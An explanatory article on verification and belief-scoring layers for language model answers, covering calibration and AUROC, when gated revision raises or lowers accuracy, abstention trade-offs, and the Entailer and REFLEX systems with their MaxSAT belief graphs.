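# Verification and belief-scoring layers for language model answers

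## How answer-checking layers work and how they are judged

An answer-checking layer is a procedure added around a language model to examine an answer the model has already given. The model is not retrained. The layer prompts the model for reasons, scores its confidence that the answer is true, or does both. Depending on the result, the layer keeps the answer, has the model try again, substitutes a different answer or withholds it.

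The case for an answer-checking layer is that a language model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, writes false answers as fluently as true ones, so the reader gets no warning. Some layers only add one yes-or-no question. Others are large. *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) adds a layer called REFLEX to a model with 11 billion parameters. For the average question, REFLEX builds a network of over 350 nodes and passes it to a logic solver. In layers of any size, a base model (or solver) produces the answer and a checker judges it. The checker can be a second model, an ordinary program, or the base model under a different prompt.

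A layer is worth using if it makes answers more accurate, or if the reasoning it displays deserves readers' trust, at a price somebody is willing to pay. Most of the controlled experiments use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and these are much less capable than the strongest commercial systems. A result for a model with 7 billion parameters may not hold for those systems, so any report of a result needs to name the model tested.

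### The four operations

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, use this example: "Which American-born Sinclair won the Nobel Prize for Literature in 1930?" The right answer is Sinclair Lewis. The question holds a trap, because the novelist Upton Sinclair was also American and never won the prize. Suppose a base model falls into it and answers "Upton Sinclair". (The model in the published example gets it right; the wrong answer and the numbers below are invented for illustration.)

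Getting that answer is the first operation. In the second, the layer prompts the model for a reasoning chain, a written series of steps in support of the answer. The model might write that Upton Sinclair was born in Baltimore, which is true, and that he won the 1930 prize, which is false. Writing out the chain lets a checker examine each statement separately. Some layers skip this operation, including the one by Xie and colleagues, which scores the answer directly.

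The third operation scores belief. The word is operational here: Kassner and colleagues count a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true, and nothing about mental states follows from that. They prefer "belief" to "knowledge" because the model may be wrong. To turn a yes or no into a number, Xie and colleagues show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability the model gives to "Yes" and to "No" as its next token. The belief score is

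P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).

If the model puts a probability of 0.24 on "Yes", 0.56 on "No", and the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.56), or 0.3.

Finally, a rule called the gate compares the score with a threshold, say 0.5, and flags any answer below it. An answer scored 0.9 would stay, but "Upton Sinclair", at 0.3, would be flagged. The layer can then prompt the model to revise the answer, perhaps pointing out the doubtful statement about the prize. It can also replace the answer with another candidate or another model's answer, or return no answer. Revision by the same model without new evidence, tools or an outside judge is called intrinsic self-correction.

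The same process can also make a correct answer wrong. A model might correctly answer "Sinclair Lewis" but give that answer a score of only 0.4. The layer would then send it back for revision, and the model might change it to "Upton Sinclair". Much of what follows compares how often this happens with how often a wrong answer is corrected.

### Where the score comes from

The yes-or-no question is one of several ways to get a belief score. A layer can multiply the probabilities the base model gave to the tokens of its answer, usually with a correction for length because longer answers otherwise tend to score lower just for being long. It can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. It can also sample several answers to the same question and calculate the share that agree with the most common one. With access to the model's internals, researchers can train a small classifier,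 called a probe, to predict whether the answer is right from the activations (the numbers the model computes while it writes). They can also train a second model to score answers. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter verifier that rates pairs of candidate answers and asks for more candidates only if it rejects both.

These sources need not agree, even about one and the same answer. Comparing them takes some way of saying what makes a score good.

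### Calibration and ranking

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), where zero is perfect. To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

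Comparing a model's average stated confidence with its accuracy over a whole test gives a rough idea of how well the two match. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, recorded both for a quiz of 102 chart-reading answers per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and got 97.1% right. Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro stated almost the same confidence, 97.8%, but got 84.3% right, so a user who saw only the stated confidence would trust the two models equally. Anthropic's Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89.3% and getting 97.1% right.

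AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It depends only on the order of the scores. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that inflates all its scores by the same amount keeps the same AUROC.

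A score can rank answers very well and still be badly calibrated. Suppose four answers score 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and only the first two are right. Every right answer outranks every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. Read as probabilities, however, the scores imply 97.5% accuracy, but only 50% of the answers are right. Flagging answers that score below 0.9 would catch neither error, while a threshold of 0.975 would flag only the two wrong answers. The scores alone don't show where to set the threshold, so the builder has to find it using questions with known answers.

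A real model's forecasts can rank problems usefully even when the probabilities are much too high. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state a probability for each. After an audit, 87 remained. The average forecast was 0.617, but the model settled only 9 of the 87, a rate of 0.103. Forecasting 0.5 for every problem would have produced a smaller squared error. The ranking was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems with forecasts of 0.75 or more, against 5 of the other 70, so the forecasts would have helped someone with a limited budget choose which problems to try first. These results rest on only nine successes, and the model made its forecasts before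 attempting the problems, which is harder than scoring a finished answer.

*Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes the opposite failure, the degenerate case of a perfectly calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.5. A model that is right 70% of the time produces such a score if it attaches 0.7 to every answer. The score is useless to a gate, which has to treat some answers differently from others.

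For a gate, ranking answers correctly matters most, but calibration affects how easily an operator can adjust it. Xie and colleagues tested five open models (Qwen3 at 4 and 30 billion parameters, Gemma-3 at 4 and 12 billion, and GLM-4 at 9 billion) on seven benchmarks. Average AUROC ranged from 0.749 to 0.810, and calibration errors ranged from 0.111 to 0.256. They then let the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model look up documents whenever its score fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a look-up only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1. After further training improved the model's calibration, the same change increased the share from 1.6% to 83.5%, which would let an operator set the threshold to suit a budget.

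No source of scores is best everywhere at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, so a builder has to test on the model at hand. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) ran gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B on 17 tasks. On mathematics, stated confidence from a single answer reached an AUROC of 0.713, while agreement between samples reached 0.706 with two samples and 0.794 with eight. The plain average of agreement and stated confidence reached 0.842 with only two samples. Stated confidence does much worse on some other models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence almost regardless of correctness, while probes on the activations reach 0.6 to 0.8 on the same items. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026)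 reports that whether token probabilities or stated confidence does better can depend on how one measures, even for identical answers.

### When revision pays

Accuracy depends as much on what happens to the flagged answers as on how good the score is, so a good score alone does not make answers more accurate.

Each answer has one of four histories. It can be right before and after, wrong before and after, wrong and then right, or right and then wrong. As Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, observes, only the last two change accuracy. So one counts them. The wrong answers make up a share of all questions equal to 1 minus the initial accuracy. The gate flags some of these, and revision turns some of the flagged ones right; that last share is the repair rate. The right answers make up the initial accuracy. The gate flags some of these by mistake, and the share of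 them that come back wrong is the damage rate. Subtract losses from repairs:

change in accuracy = (1 − initial accuracy) × share of wrong answers flagged × repair rate − initial accuracy × share of right answers flagged × damage rate.

*The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the identity in this form. It is exact because it is just a count of answers divided by the number of questions. Revising every answer is the special case in which both flagged shares equal 1.

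In a hypothetical example, a base model answers 1,000 questions with 80% accuracy, getting 800 right and 200 wrong. The gate flags 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, or 120 of each. Revision corrects 48 of the flagged wrong answers (a 40% repair rate) and makes 24 of the flagged right answers wrong (a 20% damage rate). The net gain of 24 answers raises accuracy by 2.4 points, to 82.4%.

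Without the gate, the reviser runs on all 1,000 answers. At the same rates as before, it corrects 80 wrong answers and spoils 160 right ones, so accuracy falls by 8 points to 72%. The reviser is twice as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, but it still lowers accuracy because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones to begin with.

That base-rate effect grows as the base model improves. If the gate and reviser stay the same but the base model is 95% accurate, 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The gate flags 30 of them, and revision repairs 12. The gate also flags about 142 of the 950 right answers, and revision spoils between 28 and 29 of those, so accuracy drops by about 1.7 points. With these rates, the gate has no net effect on accuracy when the base model is right about 89% of the time, and above that it lowers accuracy. An unchanged layer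 that used to help can therefore start to reduce accuracy when the base model is upgraded.

Rearranging the identity gives a test a builder can apply. Divide the share of wrong answers flagged by the share of right answers flagged; here that is 60/15, or 4. Revision pays if this ratio exceeds

(initial accuracy × damage rate) / ((1 − initial accuracy) × repair rate),

which is 2 at 80% accuracy and 9.5 at 95%. Every threshold gives its own pair of flagged shares, and AUROC sums up all the pairs a score can offer. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a pair of 60% and 15% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.82, slightly above the averages that Xie and colleagues measured. The invented gate is thus a fairly good one by the standard of small open models. Chen and colleagues turn the same condition into a minimum AUROC for a given task.

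For simplicity, the example uses the same repair and damage rates with and without the gate. In practice, a new threshold changes which answers go to revision, and low-confidence answers may be easier or harder to fix than the rest. Zhang has measured how much these rates vary, across 29 open-weight models.

Zhang compares each gate both with keeping every first answer and with revising every one, because a comparison with the first answers alone would credit the gate with the reviser's gains. If the invented model starts at 40% accuracy, for example, the gate adds 13.2 points, but revising every answer adds 16, because the gate blocks more repairs than losses.

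### Declining to answer

If the layer withholds flagged answers, there are no repairs and no damage. Coverage (the share of questions the system answers) and precision (the share of those answers that are right) then replace accuracy over all questions as the natural measures.

At 80% accuracy, the invented gate flags 240 answers and lets 760 through, of which 680 are right. If the system declines to give the flagged answers, coverage is 76% and precision is about 89%. At 95% accuracy, where revision did harm, declining would still raise precision to nearly 98%, with coverage of about 83%. Declining raises precision whenever the gate flags wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. However, the user loses 120 right answers in the first case and over 140 in the second.

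An answer-checking layer can raise precision by selecting which answers to return, without solving any more problems. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a layer built on Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b on 100 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. By returning answers to only 35% of the questions (its coverage), the layer reached a precision of 87.6%, compared with 56.3% for the solver's first answers. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile also depends on how harmful a wrong answer is and who handles the other 65% of questions.

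### Three claims about the reasoning

A reasoning chain printed under an answer looks like an account of where the answer came from. People conflate three different claims about it, and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

One claim is that the reasoning caused the base model's answer, which is faithfulness in the strict sense. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) requires, among other things, that each step be causally relevant and that the chain leave out no critical cause. Its test of relevance is to replace a step with its negation. If the answer stays the same, the step was not causally relevant. A model could produce "Sinclair Lewis" from a strong association between the name and the prize, and then write two true sentences about his life because the layer required reasons. Those sentences were written after the answer was produced, so at best they describe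 what produced it.

A weaker claim is that the reasoning determined the answer of the whole system, meaning the model plus the layer. A builder can guarantee this by design. In REFLEX, the logic solver adjusts the true-or-false labels on a network of statements until they conflict as little as possible. The system then takes its final answer from the adjusted network, whatever happened inside the model that wrote the statements. Kassner and colleagues call their explanations faithful in this sense and explicitly make no claim about the model's internal reasoning.

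The remaining claim is that the argument is valid, meaning that the steps shown support the conclusion, however anyone arrived at it. A valid argument can have false premises. An illustration from the REFLEX work includes the valid argument that rodents give live birth and a spider is a rodent, so spiders give live birth. A correct answer can also come with an invalid argument. Gupta and colleagues had an outside language model audit 105 accepted chains, and in 25 of them the answer matched the key but the auditor rejected the proof. No human checked these cases, so the auditor may have been wrong about some, but about a quarter is too many to treat a correct answer as proof that the argument is valid.

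The terminology adds to the confusion. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) calls a chain of reasoning "faithful" if the answer follows from it, which is much closer to validity, and "truthful" if it reflects the system's own beliefs. A reader who takes "faithful" in the strict sense will wrongly think the paper makes a claim about the model's inner workings.

### Counting the cost

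Every operation after the first adds model calls, tokens and waiting time. The amount depends heavily on the source of the score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that stated confidence and probes take roughly as much compute as a single run, while agreement among k samples takes k times as much.

Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, counts every token a method generates for a question, including critiques and reflections that the user never sees. He leaves out clock time because it depends on the hardware and on how many calls can run in parallel. Users do notice clock time, though. Seven independent attempts can run at once, while each step in a chain of critiques and rewrites has to wait for the previous one to finish.

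Tokens that a model reads also cost money, and checkers read many of them. The layer that Gupta and colleagues tested wrote 44,761 tokens per problem and read 71,628, while the solver wrote 5,284 and read 795 in a single attempt. The layer's token use therefore equals that of about 8.5 attempts if only written tokens count, and about 19 if all tokens count. Comparisons between methods need to state which count they use, because counting all tokens more than doubles the budget allowed to the rival method.

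When a layer checks only some questions, the average tokens and time it adds per question are lower than what each check takes. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a checking call on a grade-school arithmetic problem takes 4,008 tokens and 27.8 seconds, but only problems on which the solver's samples disagree get one. Averaged over all problems, checking adds 1,038 tokens and 7.2 seconds. The average determines the bill, but a user whose problem is checked waits the full 27.8 seconds. Gates that decide whether to revise an answer also save money by skipping some questions, if they act before the revision is generated. Zhang points out that a gate that looks only at the first answer avoids unneeded revisions, while a rule that chooses between the first answer and its revision has to generate both.

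Almost any method that lets a model write more text will beat a single attempt, so a gain over a single attempt does not show that the checking helped. The standard baseline is self-consistency, which samples several answers independently and returns the most frequent one, with no critique or judge. In Mirzaei's set-up, Self-Refine with three rounds of criticism and rewriting takes seven calls, so the fair comparison is with self-consistency using seven samples.

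Mirzaei compared Self-Refine and six other methods with self-consistency, giving self-consistency the same number of tokens as each method used. The tests used Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. No method was reliably better than self-consistency in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method was reliably worse. The 7-billion model's results on competition mathematics show why matching the token count matters. Self-Refine got 66.7% right using 2,627 tokens, the same score as one plain attempt using 543 tokens, while self-consistency got 73.0% using 2,627 tokens.

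When a model's most likely answer is wrong, voting over more samples only strengthens the wrong majority, as *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains. Voting also has little to fix in stronger models. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that on 1,037 questions in the style of the American law school admission test, a vote over five samples corrected OpenAI's GPT-5 on only 18. When GPT-5 erred, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. An equal budget is still the fair basis for comparing a layer with voting there, but a vote that changes almost nothing is easy to beat. A layer that bases its score on agreement among samples will also score those repeated errors highest.

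## Entailer and REFLEX: deriving an answer from statements the model believes

Two systems from the Allen Institute for AI introduced the full design, in which a layer writes out reasons for an answer, scores the model's belief in each reason and uses the result to decide the answer. Tafjord and colleagues built Entailer in 2022, and Kassner and colleagues built REFLEX on top of it in 2023. Both groups wanted a system whose answers follow from other statements the model affirms, because a model's answer alone doesn't show how, or whether, it follows from them.

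Both systems use the same model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5. It is far weaker than current models, so comparisons of the model with and without each system's layer are more informative today than the absolute scores.

### How Entailer builds a proof

Entailer answers multiple-choice questions by first turning each option into a statement. For example, a question about what a magnet will stick to yields one statement about a belt buckle, another about a wooden table, and so on. The model then writes premises that would together imply a given statement. It also gives a statement on its own a direct score between 0 and 1 for whether it is true, taken from the probability the model assigns to the word "true". Finally, it gives a similar score for whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises, regardless of whether the premises are true.

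An ordinary T5 model can't do these jobs well, so Tafjord and colleagues trained one to do them. They used 1,313 questions from EntailmentBank, a collection of science questions with worked-out proofs of the right answers. Those proofs are all good, and training also requires bad ones, so the researchers had an early version of Entailer write proofs for wrong answers (a rabbit has six legs, because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs) and paid crowdworkers to mark the faults in 3,673 of them. They then froze the model and tested it on other datasets.

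To support a statement, Entailer generates up to six alternative sets of premises. It throws out any set in which a premise or the inference scores below 0.5, and scores each of the others:

proof score = (product of the premise scores) × inference score.

When asked directly, the real model was unsure about the statement "A suit of armor conducts electricity". Suppose its direct score is 0.6 (all the numbers here are invented). The model generates two premises and scores each one: a suit of armor is made of metal (0.9), and metals conduct electricity (0.95). It scores the inference from these premises to the statement at 0.98. The proof score is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.84. A statement keeps the higher of its direct score and its proof score, so this one rises from 0.6 to 0.84.

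Entailer then tries to prove each premise in the same way. If it finds an argument that scores 0.97 for the armor being metal, that premise rises from 0.9 to 0.97, and the statement above it rises to 0.90. If its best argument scores only 0.8, it drops the argument and the premise stays at 0.9. Every factor in the product is at most 1, so each extra premise can only lower the score, and ten premises at 0.95 come to 0.60 even with a perfect inference. A proof therefore helps only if it breaks an uncertain statement into parts the model scores very highly. This works for the suit of armor but does little for "Jupiter is the largest planet in the Solar System", which the model has to recall rather than derive.

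The published algorithm departs from the keep-the-higher rule in two places. Deep in the tree, it compares confidences instead of raw scores. A direct score of 0.05 counts as 0.95 confidence that the statement is false, so a proof that scores 0.84 doesn't override it. At the top, Entailer ignores the direct score and ranks the candidate answers by their proofs alone, which guarantees that it returns the answer with the best proof.

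### Entailer's accuracy and the quality of its proofs

Tafjord and colleagues tested Entailer on 500 questions from OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 557 from QuaRTz, which is about how one quantity affects another. In its best configuration, Entailer got 75.2% right on OpenBookQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz. When the same model answered directly, by picking the option with the highest direct score, it got 75.2% and 74.1%. The differences are not significant, and neither is the difference between proofs one step deep and proofs up to three steps deep.

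Entailer and direct answering had equal totals on OpenBookQA, but they got different questions right. Tafjord and colleagues found 51 questions that direct answering got right and Entailer got wrong. If that count belongs to the best configuration, Entailer must have corrected 51 others to reach the same total. It would then have corrected about 41% of direct answering's errors (its repair rate) and replaced about 14% of its correct answers with wrong ones (its damage rate). Always choosing the correct answer when either method gave it would have scored 85%. Tafjord and colleagues tried returning whichever answer had the higher confidence, but found no significant gain. This also meant that the returned answer was no longer guaranteed to be the one with the best proof, and on 14% to 17% of questions it wasn't.

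A third of the 51 failures came from a false belief, such as the premise that plants in a desert are forced closer together as water gets scarcer. A fifth came from faulty questions. The remaining 47% were reasoning errors, and the most common kind was a proof that nearly repeated its conclusion as a premise. The scoring formula does little to discourage such circular proofs. The premise scores about as high as the conclusion and the inference scores close to perfect, so their product is only slightly lower than the conclusion's own score.

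People preferred Entailer's proofs to the explanations from Macaw, an earlier question-answering model from the same institute, which writes its explanations as loose sentences. Six annotators recruited at the institute compared 100 pairs of explanations without knowing that two systems had produced them. They preferred Entailer's 57% of the time and Macaw's 23%. They judged that the conclusion clearly followed from the premises in over 70% of Entailer's proofs and 34% of Macaw's explanations, and that about 90% of Entailer's premises were correct.

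The proofs for all 100 questions supported correct answers, though, and were one step deep. The result shows that Entailer can explain a right answer clearly, but not whether a reader could use a proof to catch a wrong one, which is what a checking layer is for. It also doesn't isolate the effect of checking beliefs, because Macaw was trained differently from Entailer. Tafjord and colleagues saw no point in testing Entailer without its belief checks because they thought its explanations would necessarily get worse. They are very likely right, but a builder would need that test to know how much worse.

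### REFLEX: one graph for all the answers

Entailer proves each candidate answer separately, so the model can label a statement true in one proof and its opposite true in another. REFLEX puts the statements for all the answers into one network, called a belief graph, and resolves the contradictions it finds.

REFLEX uses Entailer's frozen model for the same three jobs. Starting from the candidate answers, the model writes premises, then premises for those premises, to a depth of five. Each statement goes into the graph with the model's verdict (true or false) and a confidence. Each inference goes in as a rule that if its premises are true, so is its conclusion. A small separate model writes the negation of every statement, and the negation gets its own verdict and, if the depth limit allows, its own supporting premises. Under a further rule, exactly one of the two should be true. Under the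 last rule, at least one candidate answer has to be true, and preferably only one.

REFLEX then looks for the set of true-or-false labels with the lowest total cost:

cost = sum of the confidences of all reversed verdicts + sum of the weights of all broken rules.

Keeping the model's verdict adds no penalty. The weight of an inference rule is the model's confidence in the inference, while the other rules have fixed weights. Only the rule requiring at least one true answer has an infinite weight, so no solution can break it. The rule against two true answers can be broken, because some questions have several acceptable answers and the task is to choose the best.

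This is a weighted MaxSAT problem. The goal in a satisfiability (SAT) problem is to find true-or-false values that meet every condition on a list. When no values do, a weighted MaxSAT solver looks for the values that minimize the total weight of the broken conditions. The solver in REFLEX finds the exact optimum. REFLEX then deletes the rules that the optimal labels still break, so the final graph contains no contradictions.

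The model's raw confidences cluster near 0 and 1, so Kassner and colleagues rescale them before using them as penalties. A confidence c in a statement becomes e^(9(c − 1)). The penalty for reversing a verdict is then 0.91 at a confidence of 0.99, 0.41 at 0.9, and about 0.01 at 0.5. In effect, beliefs have little influence on the solver's result unless the model is nearly certain of them. The researchers set this scale and eight other values using a separate batch of EntailmentBank questions.

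### The giraffe and the spider

Kassner and colleagues explain the system with the question "Which animal gives live birth? (A) giraffe (B) spider". When asked about each animal separately, the model labels both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth" as true. It assigns higher confidence to the spider statement, so direct answering gets the question wrong. The model also labels "spiders do not give live birth" as true.

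The penalties in this example are invented, except the weights of the last two rules, which are close to the real ones. The penalty is 0.8 for reversing "giraffes give live birth", 0.9 for reversing "spiders give live birth", and 0.7 for reversing "spiders do not give live birth". The graph's argument for the giraffe is that mammals give live birth and a giraffe is a mammal. The model labels both premises true with confidence of at least 0.9, and the penalty for breaking the inference is 0.9. The argument for the spider is that rodents give live birth and a spider is a rodent. Suppose the model labels "a spider is a rodent" false, so this argument does not support the spider answer. The penalty is 1.1 for giving a statement and its negation the same label, and 1.0 for accepting two answers.

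| Verdicts reversed | Cost of reversals | Rules still broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Spider statement and its negation both true (1.1); two answers (1.0) | 2.1 |
| "Spiders do not give live birth" | 0.7 | Two answers (1.0) | 1.7 |
| "Spiders do not give live birth" and "giraffes give live birth" | 1.5 | Argument for the giraffe (0.9) | 2.4 |
| "Spiders give live birth" | 0.9 | None | 0.9 |

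The last option has the lowest total penalty, so REFLEX answers "giraffe". It reverses the answer the model was more confident in, because keeping it would have meant breaking a rule or reversing other beliefs, for a higher total penalty.

The outcome depends on the model's other beliefs being right. If the model had affirmed with a confidence of 0.95 that a spider is a rodent, the argument for the spider would count. Rejecting the spider would then mean breaking that argument as well, for a total penalty of 1.8. The second row would have the lowest penalty, at 1.7, so REFLEX would accept both animals.

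### Consistency went up and accuracy did not

Kassner and colleagues take every rule whose premises the system labels true and measure consistency as the share of those rules whose conclusion it also labels true. They tested REFLEX on three sets of questions.

| Test set | Questions | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
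| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The changes in accuracy amount to about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OpenBookQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. On the questions the researchers used for tuning, accuracy had risen from 78.6% to 81.8%, but nearly all of that gain disappeared on new questions.

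The rise in consistency mostly confirms that the solver works, because the solver tries to break as few heavily weighted rules as it can, and the consistency measure counts broken rules in the same graph. The rules linking statements to their negations contribute the most to the rise. When Kassner and colleagues hid those rules from the solver, consistency on the tuning questions was 90.4% instead of 96.1%.

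Making the statements more consistent doesn't necessarily make the answers more accurate. A graph has hundreds of statements and only a handful of them are candidate answers, so the solver can resolve many contradictions without changing the answer. A contradiction also shows only that at least one of several statements is false, not which one. The solver keeps the beliefs the model is more confident about, directly or through supporting arguments. Where the model is confidently wrong, the solver therefore restores consistency by changing the model's beliefs about true statements to fit the false ones.

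Kassner and colleagues examined 50 EntailmentBank questions that REFLEX got wrong. In about 30% of cases, the graph lacked a rule it needed. When asked whether a human cannot survive losing the liver, a lung or a kidney, the system chose the lung because the graph did not include the fact that a person with two lungs can live with one. In about another 30%, the solver failed to correct a false belief. For example, the model had high confidence that river deltas are reservoirs and that reservoirs always provide fresh water, so the solver reversed the model's correct verdict that deltas are not a dependable source of fresh water, which made the system more consistent but less accurate.

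Bad rules caused about 10% of the errors. One such rule was that if some people don't mind not moving for an hour, and breathing is a kind of movement, then some people don't mind not breathing for an hour. Ambiguous wording and questions with more than one valid answer each caused about another 10%. A better solver would fix few of these errors, since the solver already finds the optimum. The system lacks information that the model doesn't have or didn't generate.

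Consistency also tracks correctness more closely in some subjects than in others, even when no solver is involved. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (Wu, Jiang and Aragam, 2026) put an irrelevant sentence on a related topic before a question and measured how much a model's answers shifted. As a belief score, answer stability had an average AUROC across 16 models of 0.917 on arithmetic word problems but only 0.597 on high-school statistics questions.

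### What the explanation covers

REFLEX's explanations are faithful only to the model and layer combined. In the giraffe example, the final graph shows that "a giraffe is a mammal" helped decide the answer, but it doesn't show why the model affirmed that sentence.

The unrepaired graph can show a user that the model's direct answer does not follow from its beliefs. One test question asks what heating ice will do. The model affirmed that heating ice makes it melt, that melting ice leaves a puddle, and that these two facts imply that heating ice leaves a puddle, but it denied that conclusion. REFLEX reversed the denial and got the question right.

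Kassner and colleagues did not run a user study, so it is unknown whether users would learn this. A graph with hundreds of statements is also much harder to read than the short proofs that Entailer's annotators saw.

### What the proofs cost

Answering a four-option question directly takes four model calls, one to score each statement. A REFLEX graph of 350 nodes takes about 90 times as many, assuming one call per node. The ratio could be higher, because a statement may need one call to score it and another to generate its premises.

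The reported run times fit this estimate. Kassner and colleagues report about two seconds per call and, in their appendix, around 600 nodes in a typical graph. If the calls for each level of the graph run at once, a question takes about 10 seconds. If the calls run one after another, 600 of them would take 20 minutes, though the paper's estimate is "several minutes". The solver takes less than a millisecond. On a single graphics processor with 48 gigabytes of memory, Entailer took about 80 seconds per four-option question with one-step proofs and about 360 seconds with proofs up to three steps deep.

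Neither group compared its system with a base model that used the same amount of computation on a simpler method, such as a vote over many samples. When accuracy is the same, the extra computation adds only an explanation. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with newer and larger models too, and thought prompts could replace the special training, but they left testing this to others.

### Earlier systems that did gain accuracy

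Three systems used a MaxSAT solver before REFLEX, and all three had reported gains in answer accuracy. The source of their rules explains much of the difference.

*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's answers to thousands of yes-or-no questions about animals and plants, and had the solver reconcile them with 2,612 rules that people had gathered and checked, such as "if something is a dog, it has a tail." Consistency rose from 72.5% to 96.0%, and F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed truths against false alarms, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. The model, a smaller version of Macaw, recognized about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it affirmed were true, so when two affirmed statements clashed there was a good chance of finding a false one. Even so, the solver sometimes reversed a correct answer, as when it concluded that a rat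 is a cat because rats have tails and catch mice.

In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) replaced the handmade rules with a second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Their system, ConCoRD, raised the F1 of the same Macaw model from 0.831 to 0.914 and its consistency from 0.835 to 0.920. When they used the BeliefBank rules instead of the second model's judgments, consistency was higher, at 0.934, but F1 was lower, at 0.862.

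In *Maieutic Prompting* (Jung, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's GPT-3 explains why a statement is true and why it is false, then does the same for its own explanations, up to 18 of them. The solver picks the most coherent set, again with help from a separate model that judges contradictions. On three true-or-false benchmarks, accuracy was 72.5%, 69.5% and 85.2%, compared with 61.4%, 60.8% and 70.5% for self-consistency with the same GPT-3 model.

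Each of these systems used something outside the base model, either rules written by people or a second model trained on inference. In REFLEX, every rule except the logic of negation and of choosing one answer comes from the same model whose beliefs the rules are supposed to correct. Maieutic prompting also had more room to improve, since GPT-3 without explanations got only 54% to 60% of the statements right (guessing gets about half), while REFLEX started from 74% to 80%. The models and tests differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

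### Solver checks since 2025

In systems up to and including REFLEX, the solver selects which of a model's statements to keep. Most later systems use the solver to check a formal translation of the problem or of the model's reasoning, and the model then corrects any errors the solver finds.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) applies this to reasoning chains. A language model translates each step into first-order logic, and the solver Z3 tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the model searches the source document and common sense for the missing premise and states it explicitly. For example, the step from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023" needs a premise about how age relates to birth year. Z3 proves that an inference is valid, whereas in Entailer the model only scored its validity. A language model still judges whether the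 premises are acceptable.

When the method is used to decide which answers to return, precision rises but coverage falls sharply. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 45.2% of the chains passed on ProofWriter, a set of artificial logic puzzles, and 94.1% of those led to the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all chains. On biomedical questions, 25.3% passed, and precision was 84.3% compared with 81.4%, a small gain for a system that would leave three quarters of the questions unanswered. On tax law questions, 15.2% passed, and precision was 87.0% compared with 80.0%.

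Much of the difficulty lies in the translation. The survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that a person who reads a book gains knowledge. Given that Harry read *Walden*, a solver can't conclude that Harry gained knowledge, because the translation leaves out that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system designed to correct such mistakes. When the solver finds that a translated problem has no solution, the system extracts a minimal set of conditions that cannot all hold. The model then compares these conditions with the original text and revises its translation.

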